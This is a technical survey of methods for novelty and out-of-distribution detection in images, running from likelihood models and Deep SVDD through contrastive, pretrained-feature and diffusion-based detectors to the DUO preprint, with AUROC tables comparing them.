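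A tiny error in a model could make it rank foreign images above familiar ones. Suppose there are a million possible photographs, all equally likely, and 10,000 images of house numbers with a true probability of zero. A model that wrongly moves 1% of the probability to the house numbers gives each of them 0.000001, slightly more than the 0.00000099 left for each photograph. Its average loss on photographs rises by only about 0.01 nats, from 13.82 to 13.83. With 100 house numbers, moving 0.01% is enough, and the loss rises by about 0.0001 nats.

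A rough calculation from the Glow results suggests that the real error is far smaller still. A Glow trained on SVHN needs 2.057 bits per dimension for a house number, or about 6,320 bits per image, so there may be around 2⁶³²⁰ plausible house numbers. The CIFAR-10 model gives each a probability of about 2⁻⁷³⁴⁰. If they are all about equally likely, their total probability under that model is 2⁻¹⁰²⁰. The model would never generate one, and removing that probability would improve its training loss too little to measure. Better training on photographs alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

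Le Lan and Dinh reply that any Gaussian noise in the photographs, however slight, gives every image a density above zero, including house numbers. Zhang and colleagues concede that their assumption is untestable. The reply seems weak for this pair of datasets, since noise too small to see would leave house numbers with an extremely low density, and a perfect model would still rank them last in pixel coordinates. It matters more for images that could belong to the class but rarely do, such as a cat photographed from an odd angle, because their density is positive and their ranking depends on the coordinates.

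Both sides agree that a detector needs some assumption about the inputs it should reject. Zhang and colleagues prove that, even with the true density, every test on single inputs does no better than guessing against at least one alternative distribution. For instance, if points come from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, reflecting some of them across an axis can move all the points into two opposite quadrants. Each point keeps its distance from the centre and therefore its density under the Gaussian, so a test based on that density cannot detect the change.

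### Thin regions

Researchers have offered two explanations for why the small misplaced probability collects on simple images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that smooth images occupy less volume because far more pixel combinations make a textured pattern than a smooth one. Kamkari and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, base their explanation on dimension. Around a simple image, a model's density may extend in only a few directions and be extremely thin in all the others. Such a thin region can have a very high density but contain very little probability.

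For example, suppose a distribution in the plane mixes two clouds of points. The first is a standard Gaussian. The second supplies one point in a million and has the same spread as the first in one direction, but a billionth of that spread in the other. The peak density of the second is 1,000 times that of the first. Images vary in thousands of directions, so a cloud of images needs far less narrowing in each direction to have the same effect. Halving the spread in 1,000 directions multiplies the peak density by 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

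Kamkari and colleagues therefore estimate the local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the model's density extends around an input. Their detector rejects an input if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its dimension is low. Unlike the typicality test, it works on single images, and it needs no second model or compressor. It would still accept an OOD image whose likelihood and dimension are both ordinary, as is likely for a photograph of an unfamiliar object taken with the same camera.

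## From pixels to learned features, 2018 to 2026

Reconstruction error and likelihood both score an image by its pixels, and the pixels of a ship under a grey sky are close to those of a plane under the same sky. Competing detectors, which generate no images, use a neural network to turn each image into features, a list of numbers that ideally describes what the image shows, and then measure how unusual those features are.

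### Deep SVDD and the collapse to one point

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, objected that earlier deep detectors learned some other task, usually reconstruction, and then borrowed the result for detection. Their method, Deep SVDD, takes the enclosing sphere of support vector data description and lets a network φ learn the features in which to draw it. The simpler of its two versions minimises

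(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wₗ‖²

The first term is the average squared distance between the features of the n training images and a fixed centre c. The second penalises large weights Wₗ in each layer l, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. After training, the novelty score of an input x is ‖φ(x) − c‖². To map every cat image close to c, the network should have to learn what cats have in common.

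The network could also output c for every input, in which case every distance would be zero and the detector would accept everything. Ruff and colleagues call this "hypersphere collapse". It is the same trivial solution as a classifier that labels every image "in-class". A layer that computes wx + b can collapse this way by setting w to 0 and using the constant b to produce c, and the penalty on large weights pushes w toward 0.

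Ruff and colleagues therefore removed all the constants b from the network. They also avoided units with an upper limit, such as sigmoids, because a sigmoid pushed to its limit outputs nearly 1 for every input and so replaces the missing constant. They fixed c at the average of the features that the network produced before Deep SVDD training began. If training could move c, the network could set all its weights to zero and move c to the resulting output.

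These rules block the obvious ways the network could produce the same output for every input. The network can still map dogs close to c along with the cats, because the loss is computed only on cats.

On MNIST, Deep SVDD averaged an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.897 for an autoencoder with the same encoder design. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 0.648 over the ten classes, while kernel density estimation on the pixels, after PCA, averaged 0.649 in the same paper. The OCGAN paper reports 0.610 for kernel density estimation, so preprocessing probably matters a lot. Kernel density estimation did best on trucks, deer and frogs, which Ruff and colleagues attribute to the overall layout of these pictures. Most truck images, for example, have street below and sky above. A one-class objective alone was therefore not enough to produce better features than pixels for photographs.

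### Predicting the transformation

A classifier learns useful features because it has to tell classes apart, but a one-class training set has no second class. *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations* (Golan and El-Yaniv, 2018) creates artificial classes by applying 72 combinations of flips, shifts and rotations to every training image. The 5,000 training images of a CIFAR-10 class become 360,000, each labelled with its transformation, and an ordinary classifier learns to predict the label.

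To score a new image x, the detector applies all 72 transformations T₁ to T₇₂ and checks how well the classifier recognises them. The simple version of the score is

(1/72) Σ P(j | Tⱼ(x))

where P(j | Tⱼ(x)) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct transformation. A high average means in-class, so the novelty score is the average with its sign reversed. The published results use a slightly better version, which compares the classifier's full output with its usual outputs on training images.

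To recognise that a car is upside down, a network has to find something like its wheels or roof, which it doesn't need to do to rebuild the car's pixels. The average AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.860. On cars it was 0.957, whereas OCGAN had scored 0.531, close to chance. The network was also larger than Deep SVDD's, so the new task may not explain the whole difference. On a separate set of cat and dog photographs, the method averaged 0.888, while the best of the methods it was compared with averaged 0.525.

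The training still contains no reason for the classifier to fail on other classes. A network that can tell when a cat is upside down may well be able to tell when a dog is. Golan and El-Yaniv showed how much depends on the choice of transformation with two digits:

| Trained on | Out-of-class | The classifier tells the original from | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | its mirror image | 0.646 |
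| 3 | 8 | its mirror image | 0.957 |
| 8 | 3 | a copy shifted by 7 pixels | 0.919 |

An 8 looks much the same in a mirror, so a network trained on 8s learns little from the task of detecting reflections. It has as much trouble with 8s as with a 3, so its errors don't show that the 3 is novel. Detecting shifts works because the network can recognise when an 8 has been shifted.

They also tried blurring, sharpening and brightness changes, but dropped them because performance got worse. A user with only in-class images could not have measured this drop directly.

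### CSI: pushing an image away from its rotated copies

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, started from contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise two altered copies of the same image. The alterations are things like crops and colour changes. The network gives each copy a list of features z, and training brings the two copies' features together while pushing them away from those of other images. For one copy, the loss is

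−log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z, z′)/τ) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two feature lists and ignores their lengths. z⁺ is the feature list of the other copy of the same image, the sum runs over z⁺ and all the other images in the batch, and τ is a constant.

Treating rotated copies as the same image had sometimes made this method's features worse, so Tack and colleagues treated them as different images. Training then pushes the features of a cat away from those of the same cat on its side. The rotated cat is meant to serve as a mild example of an out-of-class image, so that no real ones have to be collected.

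Suppose τ is 0.5, the two copies of a cat have similarity 0.9, and each of two other images has similarity 0.1 to the first copy. The loss is about 0.34. Adding a rotated version of the cat to the other images, with similarity 0.8 to the first copy, raises the loss to 0.80. Training can lower the loss to 0.47 by reducing that similarity to 0.1, which requires the features to encode the cat's orientation. As in Golan and El-Yaniv's method, a small classifier also learns to predict the rotation.

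The basic score for a new image x is

maxₘ sim(z(xₘ), z(x)) · ‖z(x)‖

which multiplies its similarity to the most similar training image xₘ by the length of its features. Higher values mean in-class. CSI computes this for each rotation of x, adds the results and adds the rotation classifier's output.

Length helps even though the loss uses only directions. This may be because the loss can only move features at right angles to their current direction, which makes them slightly longer. Training images would then get long features as a by-product of many such steps. Tack and colleagues suggest instead that lengthening the features of in-class images is an easy way to reduce the loss, and Salehi and colleagues repeat this in their survey. That seems less likely, because multiplying a feature list by ten leaves its cosine similarities unchanged.

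CSI averaged 0.943 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.901 for a 2019 method by Hendrycks and colleagues that also predicts rotations and shifts. CSI also offers a way to choose transformations without out-of-class data. The user trains an ordinary contrastive network, measures how well it separates original images from transformed ones, and favors the transformations it separates well. For mirrored 8s, this test would presumably have given a value near 0.5, indicating that mirroring was a poor choice.

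### Features from somebody else's training data

All of these methods learn their features from 5,000 small photographs of one class. A simpler approach uses the unchanged features of a network already trained on ImageNet, a large labelled collection of photographs. Mirzae, Salehi and colleagues (2022), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, describe the nearest-neighbour version, which Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen introduced in 2020. The detector stores the features of all in-class training images. For a new image, it finds the k nearest stored feature lists and adds up the squared distances to them; k = 2 is a good choice. This version requires no training on the class, and its AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 0.925 with a standard ImageNet network.

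PANDA, by Reiss and colleagues (2021), adapts such a network to the trained class by using the Deep SVDD objective to draw its in-class features together. Because it starts from good features, PANDA reaches 0.962, whereas Deep SVDD had reached 0.648 with the same objective. Transformaly, also from 2021, uses a transformer trained on ImageNet and reaches 0.983.

The table lists average AUROCs in the one-versus-rest test on CIFAR-10. "The class" means the 5,000 training images of the trained class.

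| Year | Method | Training data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Deep SVDD | The class | 0.648 |
| 2018 | Golan and El-Yaniv | The class, in 72 versions | 0.860 |
| 2019 | OCGAN | The class | 0.657 |
| 2019 | Hendrycks and colleagues | The class, rotated and shifted | 0.901 |
| 2020 | CSI | The class, with transformed copies | 0.943 |
| 2020 | Nearest neighbours | ImageNet, then the class | 0.925 |
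| 2021 | PANDA | ImageNet, then the class | 0.962 |
| 2021 | Transformaly | ImageNet, then the class | 0.983 |
| 2022 | Mirzae and colleagues | ImageNet, then the class and images generated from it | 0.991 |

The method in the last row misranks fewer than one in a hundred pairs, so later methods can score only slightly higher on this test.

### Whether the unseen classes are unseen

ImageNet contains labelled images of dogs, ships, trucks and frogs. When a detector built on ImageNet features is trained on cats and then rejects trucks, its network has already learned to recognise trucks. Critics say that this is no longer novelty detection. Networks trained on pairs of images and captions from the web are even harder to judge, because few people could name an everyday object that is missing from those images.

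Tack and colleagues exclude from their comparison methods that train on outside examples of OOD images, and warn that such examples may bias a detector towards particular kinds of novelty. Pretraining on ImageNet is a weaker form of the same help, since the training data doesn't mark which classes will later count as out-of-class.

One defence of using a pretrained network is that only the labels for the task have to be missing. The detector still trains on cats alone, and nobody has marked trucks as something to reject. Mirzae and colleagues define novelty detection by access to normal data only, and they start from a pretrained network without treating this as a violation, though they list pretrained methods separately from those trained from scratch. This makes sense for somebody who needs a working detector, such as a hospital, which can download an ImageNet network for free and has no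 reason to do without it.

Better evidence for the defence would come from images that ImageNet does not cover. On microscope pictures of white blood cells, with one cell type as the trained class, PANDA's AUROC is 0.874 and CSI's is 0.504. ImageNet labels can hardly have taught the network those cell types. But the comparison is confounded because a cell has no right way up, so CSI may have failed for the same reason that mirror images failed with the digit 8.

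*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the critics more direct evidence. It compares 54 image classifiers on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, using images from other classes in the larger ImageNet-21K collection as OOD inputs. Networks first trained on ImageNet-21K, which contains these images, detected them much better, although their accuracy on the 1,000 classes was nearly the same as that of the other strong networks. These were ordinary classifiers, not one-class detectors, but both depend on what their features can distinguish.

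Both sides can be right about different uses. A score of 0.962 with ImageNet features is a fair estimate of how well a detector will reject everyday objects. It is a much weaker guide to how well the detector will reject a kind of object that did not exist when ImageNet was compiled, and only the methods in the table that were trained from scratch test anything like that.

### When the out-of-class images are close

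Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, questioned the practical value of tests that take their OOD images from a different dataset. They argued that the differences worth detecting are differences of meaning within a given context, such as object recognition. One-versus-rest tests on CIFAR-10 at least take all their images from the same dataset. But most of the nine other categories are very different from the trained one, so a high average can hide a failure on a similar category. A cat detector with an AUROC of 0.99 against each of eight categories and 0.60 against dogs would still average 0.947.

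Mirzae and colleagues tested for this by replacing the nine classes with a single similar one. They trained each detector on one CIFAR-10 class and tested it on that class and one class from CIFAR-100, which they chose in two ways. In the first, a separate classifier picked the CIFAR-100 class that the trained class most resembled, so all detectors trained on the same class were tested on the same second class. In the second, they used whichever class each detector was worst at rejecting.

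| Method | Standard test | Most similar class | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golan and El-Yaniv | 0.860 | 0.728 | 0.626 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.925 | 0.741 | 0.585 |
| CSI | 0.943 | 0.843 | 0.761 |
| PANDA | 0.962 | 0.832 | 0.768 |
| Transformaly | 0.983 | 0.853 | 0.823 |
| Mirzae and colleagues | 0.991 | 0.928 | 0.900 |

CSI and the nearest-neighbour method differ by 0.018 on the standard test but by 0.176 on the worst class. CSI never trained on ImageNet, yet it is about level with PANDA on both harder tests. So ImageNet features separate distant classes very well, but they do not necessarily separate close ones. After training on cats, PANDA had an AUROC of 0.500 against its worst class, foxes.

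The last column exaggerates the difficulty somewhat, because it shows the lowest of 100 results for each detector, and some will be low by chance. The middle column is the fairer comparison, and it still shows drops of 0.06 to 0.18.

The worst classes also show that the kind of mistake detectors made had changed. Deep SVDD was worst at rejecting "plain", a class of pictures of flat, open land, for eight of the ten trained classes, including cars, frogs and ships. Its AUROC against its worst class averages 0.25. (The paper prints 0.50, but that doesn't match its ten entries.) Deep SVDD therefore ranked simple landscapes as more car-like than actual cars, much as likelihood models assign higher likelihoods to simple images. CSI instead confused cats with foxes and horses with cattle.

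Some of the remaining errors arguably come from the labels. Most of the detectors did worst on pickup trucks, both when trained on cars and when trained on trucks. Whether a pickup truck counts as novel to a detector trained on trucks depends on how the categories were defined, which the detector cannot learn from 5,000 pictures of trucks.

### Near misses from a half-trained diffusion model

Mirzae and colleagues, who include ALOCC's first author Sabokrou, brought image generation back in a different role. Their generator makes examples of what the detector should reject. It is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then produce new images by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in many small steps. The method has three stages:

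1. Train a diffusion model on the in-class images, but stop early. Its pictures then resemble the class without quite belonging to it.
2. Take a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and train it to tell the real in-class images from the generated ones.
3. Store the new features of all in-class images, and score a new image by its distance from its nearest neighbours among them.

The generated images stand in for the missing out-of-class examples, much as OGNet's blended images did.

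With the pretrained transformer alone, nearest-neighbour scoring gave an AUROC of 0.910 on the standard CIFAR-10 test and 0.655 on the worst class. Training on the generated images raised these to 0.991 and 0.900. When to stop the diffusion model matters a great deal. Mirzae and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike:

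| FID when training stops | Standard test | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Above 300 | 0.968 | 0.827 |
| 100 to 200 | 0.977 | 0.871 |
| 30 to 50 | 0.991 | 0.900 |
| Below 20 | 0.926 | 0.682 |

In the first row, the images are so noisy that the network can reject them without learning much about the class. In the last row, they are so good that many are in-class images with the wrong label, and most of the benefit disappears. Mirzae and colleagues stop training when the FID is about five times the value that full training reaches, which is about 8 for a CIFAR-10 class. A user can follow this rule because FID needs only in-class images. But for higher-resolution images they stop at an FID of about 200, and it is unclear how a user would find the right value for a new kind of image.

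Mirzae and colleagues also compared generators. For CIFAR-10, images from a VAE raised the standard score only to 0.938 and those from the best GAN to 0.978. On photographs of weather conditions, the detector scored 0.865 without generated images. Images from the diffusion model raised its score to 0.970, while those from each of six other generators lowered it. They suspect that the other generators leave visible flaws in their images. If every negative has the same flaw, the network can learn to detect the flaw and ignore what the image shows.

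Training on invented negatives helps only when the real novelties resemble them. On MVTec, which contains images of industrial products with and without defects, the method reached 0.864, slightly below Transformaly's 0.879. PatchCore, which was designed for such defects, reached 0.996 there but only 0.672 on CIFAR-10. No method in the comparison was best at detecting both defects and new classes.

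### When the features lack the difference

Li and colleagues argue that better scores and larger networks cannot fully fix detectors of this kind. They mainly criticize OOD detection with ordinary classifiers, which usually relies either on how far an input's features lie from those of the training data or on how uncertain the classifier is about the input's label. They say that neither signal measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

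For the first signal, they trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. They then gave it images of dogs and scored each one by the Mahalanobis distance between its features and those of the nearest class. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. Cats were the only training class with fur and faces, so the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes them from dogs.

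If two images have the same features, no score computed from those features can separate them. Li and colleagues estimated how common such overlap is in large networks by training a linear classifier on the features of both in-distribution and OOD images, which no real detector could do. Even with a very large network trained on web images, this classifier's AUROC fell more than 0.05 short of perfect on the hardest test. They call the shortfall irreducible, but that is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

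Features can also contain the relevant difference but obscure it with other information. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions most useful for detecting a particular out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset, the AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others, so a user would have to know in advance what kind of OOD data to expect.

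A classifier's uncertainty is also an unreliable sign of novelty, but for different reasons. A small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks with high confidence. A classifier can also be uncertain about an image from the training distribution, such as a photograph containing two objects. Across 14 networks and three out-of-distribution datasets, a threshold on the classifier's top probability that accepted 95% of in-distribution images also accepted an average of 66.5% of out-of-distribution images.

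The argument about features applies at least as strongly to one-class detectors, even though they have no such labels over which to measure uncertainty. A network trained on cats alone is even less likely to learn what separates cats from dogs. The argument also suggests why ImageNet features work so well on CIFAR-10, since ImageNet's labels required the network to learn that distinction.

Li and colleagues think generative models share the problem. Suppose in-distribution data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD data follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. A model with the correct mean of 0 detects the OOD data with an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving the model's mean far to the left makes it fit the data terribly but raises the AUROC to about 0.92, because its likelihood then falls from left to right across the data. If the OOD data had a mean of −2 instead, the same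 model's AUROC would be about 0.08. The best model for detection therefore depends on the OOD data, and fitting the in-distribution data more accurately does not identify it.

A perfect density may also describe the data at the wrong level of detail. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the animals are dogs and each species is split evenly among its breeds, each breed of dog has a probability of 0.0005 and each breed of cat 0.05, so an ordinary dog is 100 times less probable than an ordinary cat. Someone who wants to reject everything except cats and dogs should group the breeds by species first, but the right grouping depends on what the user wants to reject. Li and colleagues found that diffusion models have trouble with this too. One trained on ImageNet often rebuilt noisy pictures of textures accurately, although it had never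 trained on textures.

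## Diffusion models and the return of the reconstruction failure, 2022 to 2026

The ImageNet diffusion model rebuilt unfamiliar textures, the same fault the early autoencoders had. But researchers had been using diffusion models for reconstruction-based detection since 2022 because users can adjust the models' bottleneck after training.

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. The noisy version of an image x is

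x_t = αx + βε

where ε is Gaussian noise, α is the signal coefficient, β is the noise coefficient and t is the noise level. The squares of the two coefficients usually add up to 1. At the lowest level, α is close to 1 and the noise barely damages the image. At the highest, α is close to 0 and almost nothing of the image remains. One network learns all the levels, typically 1,000 of them.

A diffusion model is a denoising autoencoder trained at many noise levels, and the noise acts as a bottleneck that limits how much information about the input can reach the output. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, used this bottleneck for novelty detection. The designer of an ordinary autoencoder has to fix the size of the code before training, but a single trained diffusion model can apply many different bottlenecks to the same test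 image by varying the noise level.

### Rebuilding an image from 100 noise levels

The method scores a test image as follows:

1. Add noise to the image at 100 evenly spaced levels, from slight to complete.
2. Remove the noise from each noisy version in small steps, which gives 100 rebuilt images.
3. Compare each rebuilt image with the original in two ways. One is the squared error between pixels. The other is LPIPS, which measures the distance between the features that AlexNet, an image classifier, computes for the two images.
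4. Convert each of the 200 distances into a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average for held-out in-class images. If the average at some level is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a distance of 14 gets a Z-score of 2.
5. Average the 200 Z-scores.

When a network trained on house numbers (SVHN) reconstructed new house numbers, the results still resembled the originals at noise levels up to about 500 or 600 out of 1,000. Reconstructions of other images began to differ from the originals after level 100. Above about level 700, the output hardly depended on the input, so the distances there carried little information, but including them in the average did no measurable harm.

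Graham and colleagues ran 15 tests on standard image datasets, and their method had the best average rank of the nine they compared. The table shows AUROCs for six of these tests, with the two distances used separately and together:

| Trained on | OOD images | Autoencoder | Diffusion, squared error | Diffusion, LPIPS | Diffusion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.032 | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
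| CIFAR-10 | Faces (CelebA) | 0.753 | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |
| Faces | SVHN | 0.027 | 0.775 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.421 | 0.863 | 0.983 | 0.990 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.994 | 0.973 | 0.923 | 0.990 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.750 | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.974 |

The first row shows the old failure with squared error alone. The diffusion model trained on photographs ranked house numbers as slightly more familiar than new photographs, even though the score used 100 different bottlenecks. The combined score succeeds on this pair because of LPIPS, which relies on features from a network trained to classify photographs. Part of the improvement over autoencoders therefore comes from pretrained features rather than the diffusion model. However, LPIPS performed at chance on faces.

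Some other tests used mirrored or upside-down copies of in-class images as OOD inputs. Upside-down faces were easy to detect, with an AUROC of 0.933, but faces mirrored left to right scored only 0.503. That low score should not count as a failure, because a mirrored face still looks like an ordinary face.

Graham and colleagues tested their diffusion model on six classes of medical images, including hand X-rays and head CT scans, using a one-versus-rest protocol. Its AUROC never fell below 0.993, but a plain autoencoder's never fell below 0.895, so the classes are fairly easy to tell apart.

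The main drawback is that scoring one image takes 5,050 runs of the network, even with a fast method of removing noise. Using 25 noise levels instead of 100 cuts this to 1,225 runs and lowers the AUROC by only about 0.006 on average. The method might be fast enough for a hospital that can wait minutes for a warning, but not for a self-driving car.

### Inpainting and pretrained features

*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) hides part of the image, rather than damaging all of it with noise, and has a diffusion model fill the gap. A model trained on faces should fill a gap in a face convincingly, but fill a gap in an image of a house number with something that does not fit.

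Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list an AUROC of 0.992 for inpainting on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where the OOD images are also small photographs of objects, it was only 0.607.

Their own method adds the noise to an image's features, which are 720 numbers taken from five stages of a network pretrained on ImageNet. A diffusion model trained on the features of in-distribution images then restores them. The novelty score measures how much the restored features differ in direction from the originals, averaged over the five stages.

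Yang and colleagues report that when a diffusion model rebuilt pixels, the error distributions of in-distribution and OOD images overlapped heavily. The feature scores separated clearly, with an AUROC of 0.989 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. That is a small gain over the 0.973 they got when they ran the method by Graham and colleagues with LPIPS included. The gains were much larger on indoor and outdoor scenes (from 0.682 to 0.998) and on handwritten characters from many alphabets (from 0.359 to 0.999).

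Pretrained features alone were not enough. An autoencoder working on the same 720 features scored 0.577 against SVHN, and a variational autoencoder scored 0.840. The autoencoder was the diffusion network without its noise-level input, and its inner layers were wider than the feature list, so it may have learned to copy the features.

The choice of pretrained network also mattered. With ResNet-50 instead, the AUROC against SVHN was 0.960, or 0.814 with plain squared error as the score. On the harder pairs, the original version reached 0.856 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 0.646 with the two datasets swapped.

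The user again has to choose how much noise to add. Yang and colleagues found the best results at 3 to 10 noise steps out of 100. With one step, the diffusion model restored both in-distribution and OOD images well, and with many steps it restored both badly. They measured this with OOD images, which a one-class user does not have.

### Why even an ideal denoiser can fail

In *DUO*, a preprint from November 2026, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic prove that pixel reconstruction can rank foreign images as more familiar than images from the training class, even with a perfect denoiser. Imperfect training could also cause this failure, because a real denoising network may learn to clean up images in general, much as ALOCC's reconstructor could.

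Let p be the distribution of in-distribution images and q the distribution of OOD images. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy image x_t. To minimise squared error, the ideal denoiser for p returns their average, weighted by how probable each one is under p. Call this average D_p, and let D_q be the output of the ideal denoiser for q. The detector uses only D_p, while D_q serves for comparison. Proposition 1 of the preprint then says that

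E_q[error] − E_p[error] = B + M

B = E_q[Var_q(x | x_t)] − E_p[Var_p(x | x_t)]

M = E_q[‖D_q − D_p‖²]

Here "error" is the squared error of D_p, and Var is the variance of the clean images that could have produced x_t, summed over pixels. Detection requires the left side to be positive.

B is how much harder OOD images are to denoise than training images when each kind has a denoiser made for it, so it is negative if the OOD images are easier. M is the extra error from using the denoiser made for the training images on OOD images. It is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. If the OOD images are easier by more than M, the detector reconstructs them better than the images it trained on.

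The proof is short. The error on an OOD image splits into two parts:

x − D_p = (x − D_q) + (D_q − D_p)

For a given x_t, the first part has mean zero and the second is fixed, so the cross term averages to zero. The square of the first part averages to the variance under q, and the square of the second gives M. On in-distribution images, the squared error of D_p averages to the variance under p. Subtracting this variance from the sum gives the proposition.

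A Gaussian example with one measurement shows how the terms combine. Suppose the training data have mean 0 and variance 1, the OOD data have mean 0 and variance 0.04, and α² and β² are both one half. The ideal denoiser for the training data multiplies the noisy input by 0.707, so it rebuilds x as 0.5x + 0.5ε. Its average squared error is 0.25 times the average of x², plus 0.25 from the noise:

- On the training distribution, the error is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.50.
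- On the OOD data, it is 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.26.
- A denoiser made for the OOD data would have an error of only 0.04, so B = 0.04 − 0.50 = −0.46.
- Using the wrong denoiser adds M = 0.22.
- The gap is −0.46 + 0.22 = −0.24.

The reconstruction error is about half as large for OOD data as for in-distribution data. With 3,072 independent measurements, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the total error would average 1,536 for in-distribution inputs and 799 for OOD inputs. The standard deviations would be only about 39 and 20, so the AUROC would be practically 0.

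More training data or a larger network could not help, because the denoiser is already ideal. Changing the noise level would not help either, because the gap in this example is −0.96β⁴, which is negative for any amount of noise. Averaging over 100 levels therefore gives the same wrong ranking.

A detector could also reject inputs with unusually low errors, just as the typicality test rejects unusually high likelihoods. That would catch the data with variance 0.04. But if the same data had a mean of 0.98, the average of x² would be almost exactly 1 and the average error would be 0.50, the same as for the training data.

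Javid and colleagues show more generally that if the training and OOD data are both Gaussian with mean zero, and the OOD data vary less in some directions and no more in any other, the OOD data always have the lower average error. Likelihood models failed in the same way on images of house numbers, which vary less than photographs.

To check whether this explains the failure on real images, they trained a separate denoiser on SVHN and used it to estimate B and M for models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Squared error gave the most inverted rankings for these models, with AUROCs of 0.148 and 0.122 against SVHN. SVHN's house numbers were much easier to denoise, and the penalty M offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage, depending on the model and the noise level. Trained networks only approximate ideal denoisers, but the sum of the two estimated terms was within 8.3% of the observed gap.

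### How strongly the network reacts to small changes

DUO adds a second score that measures how much the features inside the denoiser change when the input changes slightly. Javid and colleagues explain the idea with training data on two parallel sheets and OOD data halfway between them. With enough noise, an input could have come from either sheet, so the denoiser's output lies near the middle, where the OOD data are.

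In a one-dimensional version, suppose the training data are −1 and 1, equally often, and the OOD data are always 0. With α² and β² again one half, the ideal denoiser outputs tanh(x + ε). Its average squared error is 0.45 on the training data and 0.39 on the OOD data, so it wrongly ranks the training data as more anomalous. The variance of the clean value given the noisy input ranks the two correctly, averaging 0.45 for the training data and 0.61 for the OOD data, because it is greatest when the noisy input is near 0.

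A diffusion model does not output this variance, but one can measure it by changing the input slightly, because

Var_p(x | x_t) = (β²/α) · dD_p/dx_t

Where the denoiser is uncertain, a small change in the noisy input moves its output a long way.

DUO measures these changes in an inner layer because later layers can cancel them. In tests against SVHN, the reaction at the output was about the same for both kinds of image, or even weaker for OOD images, while the reaction in the best inner layers was clearly stronger for OOD images. The full procedure is:

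1. Add a small or moderate amount of noise to the test image.
2. Shift the noisy image slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and record how the features in the chosen layer differ. Do this for 32 directions.
3. Find the three independent patterns of change that account for most of the differences. Their combined strength is the sensitivity score.
4. Compute the reconstruction error as well, standardise both scores using 500 held-out in-distribution images, and take a weighted average.

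DUO chooses the layer and the weight without OOD images by using rotated and flipped in-distribution images as stand-ins, as CSI used rotated copies. This works fairly well, but when Javid and colleagues used real OOD images from one other dataset to choose the layer and noise levels, the average AUROC in their main benchmark rose from 0.897 to 0.920.

Sensitivity corrects inverted reconstruction only when the training data has some structure, such as separate clusters with the OOD inputs lying between them. In the Gaussian example, the ideal denoiser multiplies every input by 0.707, so the sensitivity is the same everywhere and cannot distinguish OOD inputs from normal ones.

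### DUO and its rivals

The main benchmark uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA faces. Each dataset serves in turn as the training distribution, with the other three as OOD data, for a total of 12 pairs. DUO's average AUROC is 0.897, compared with 0.838 for the strongest baseline, EigenScore (Shoushtari and colleagues, 2026). EigenScore also measures the denoiser's uncertainty, but at the denoiser's output.

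Other recent methods use different properties of a diffusion model. DiffPath (2024) and DiffPathV2 (2025) measure the geometry of the path an image takes as the model gradually turns it into noise. GEPC (2026) checks whether the model responds consistently to transformed copies of an image. SCOPED (2026) compares the slope of the model's log density with its curvature.

The table shows seven of the 12 pairs. DDPM-OOD is the 2022 method with 100 noise levels. The two columns before DUO show each of DUO's two scores on its own.

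| Trained on | OOD images | DDPM-OOD | DiffPathV2 | EigenScore | Error alone | Sensitivity alone | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.870 | 0.724 | 0.661 | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 |
| Faces | SVHN | 0.992 | 0.969 | 0.888 | 0.558 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.963 | 0.969 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 |
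| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.535 | 0.880 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.483 | 0.642 | 0.524 | 0.633 | 0.657 |
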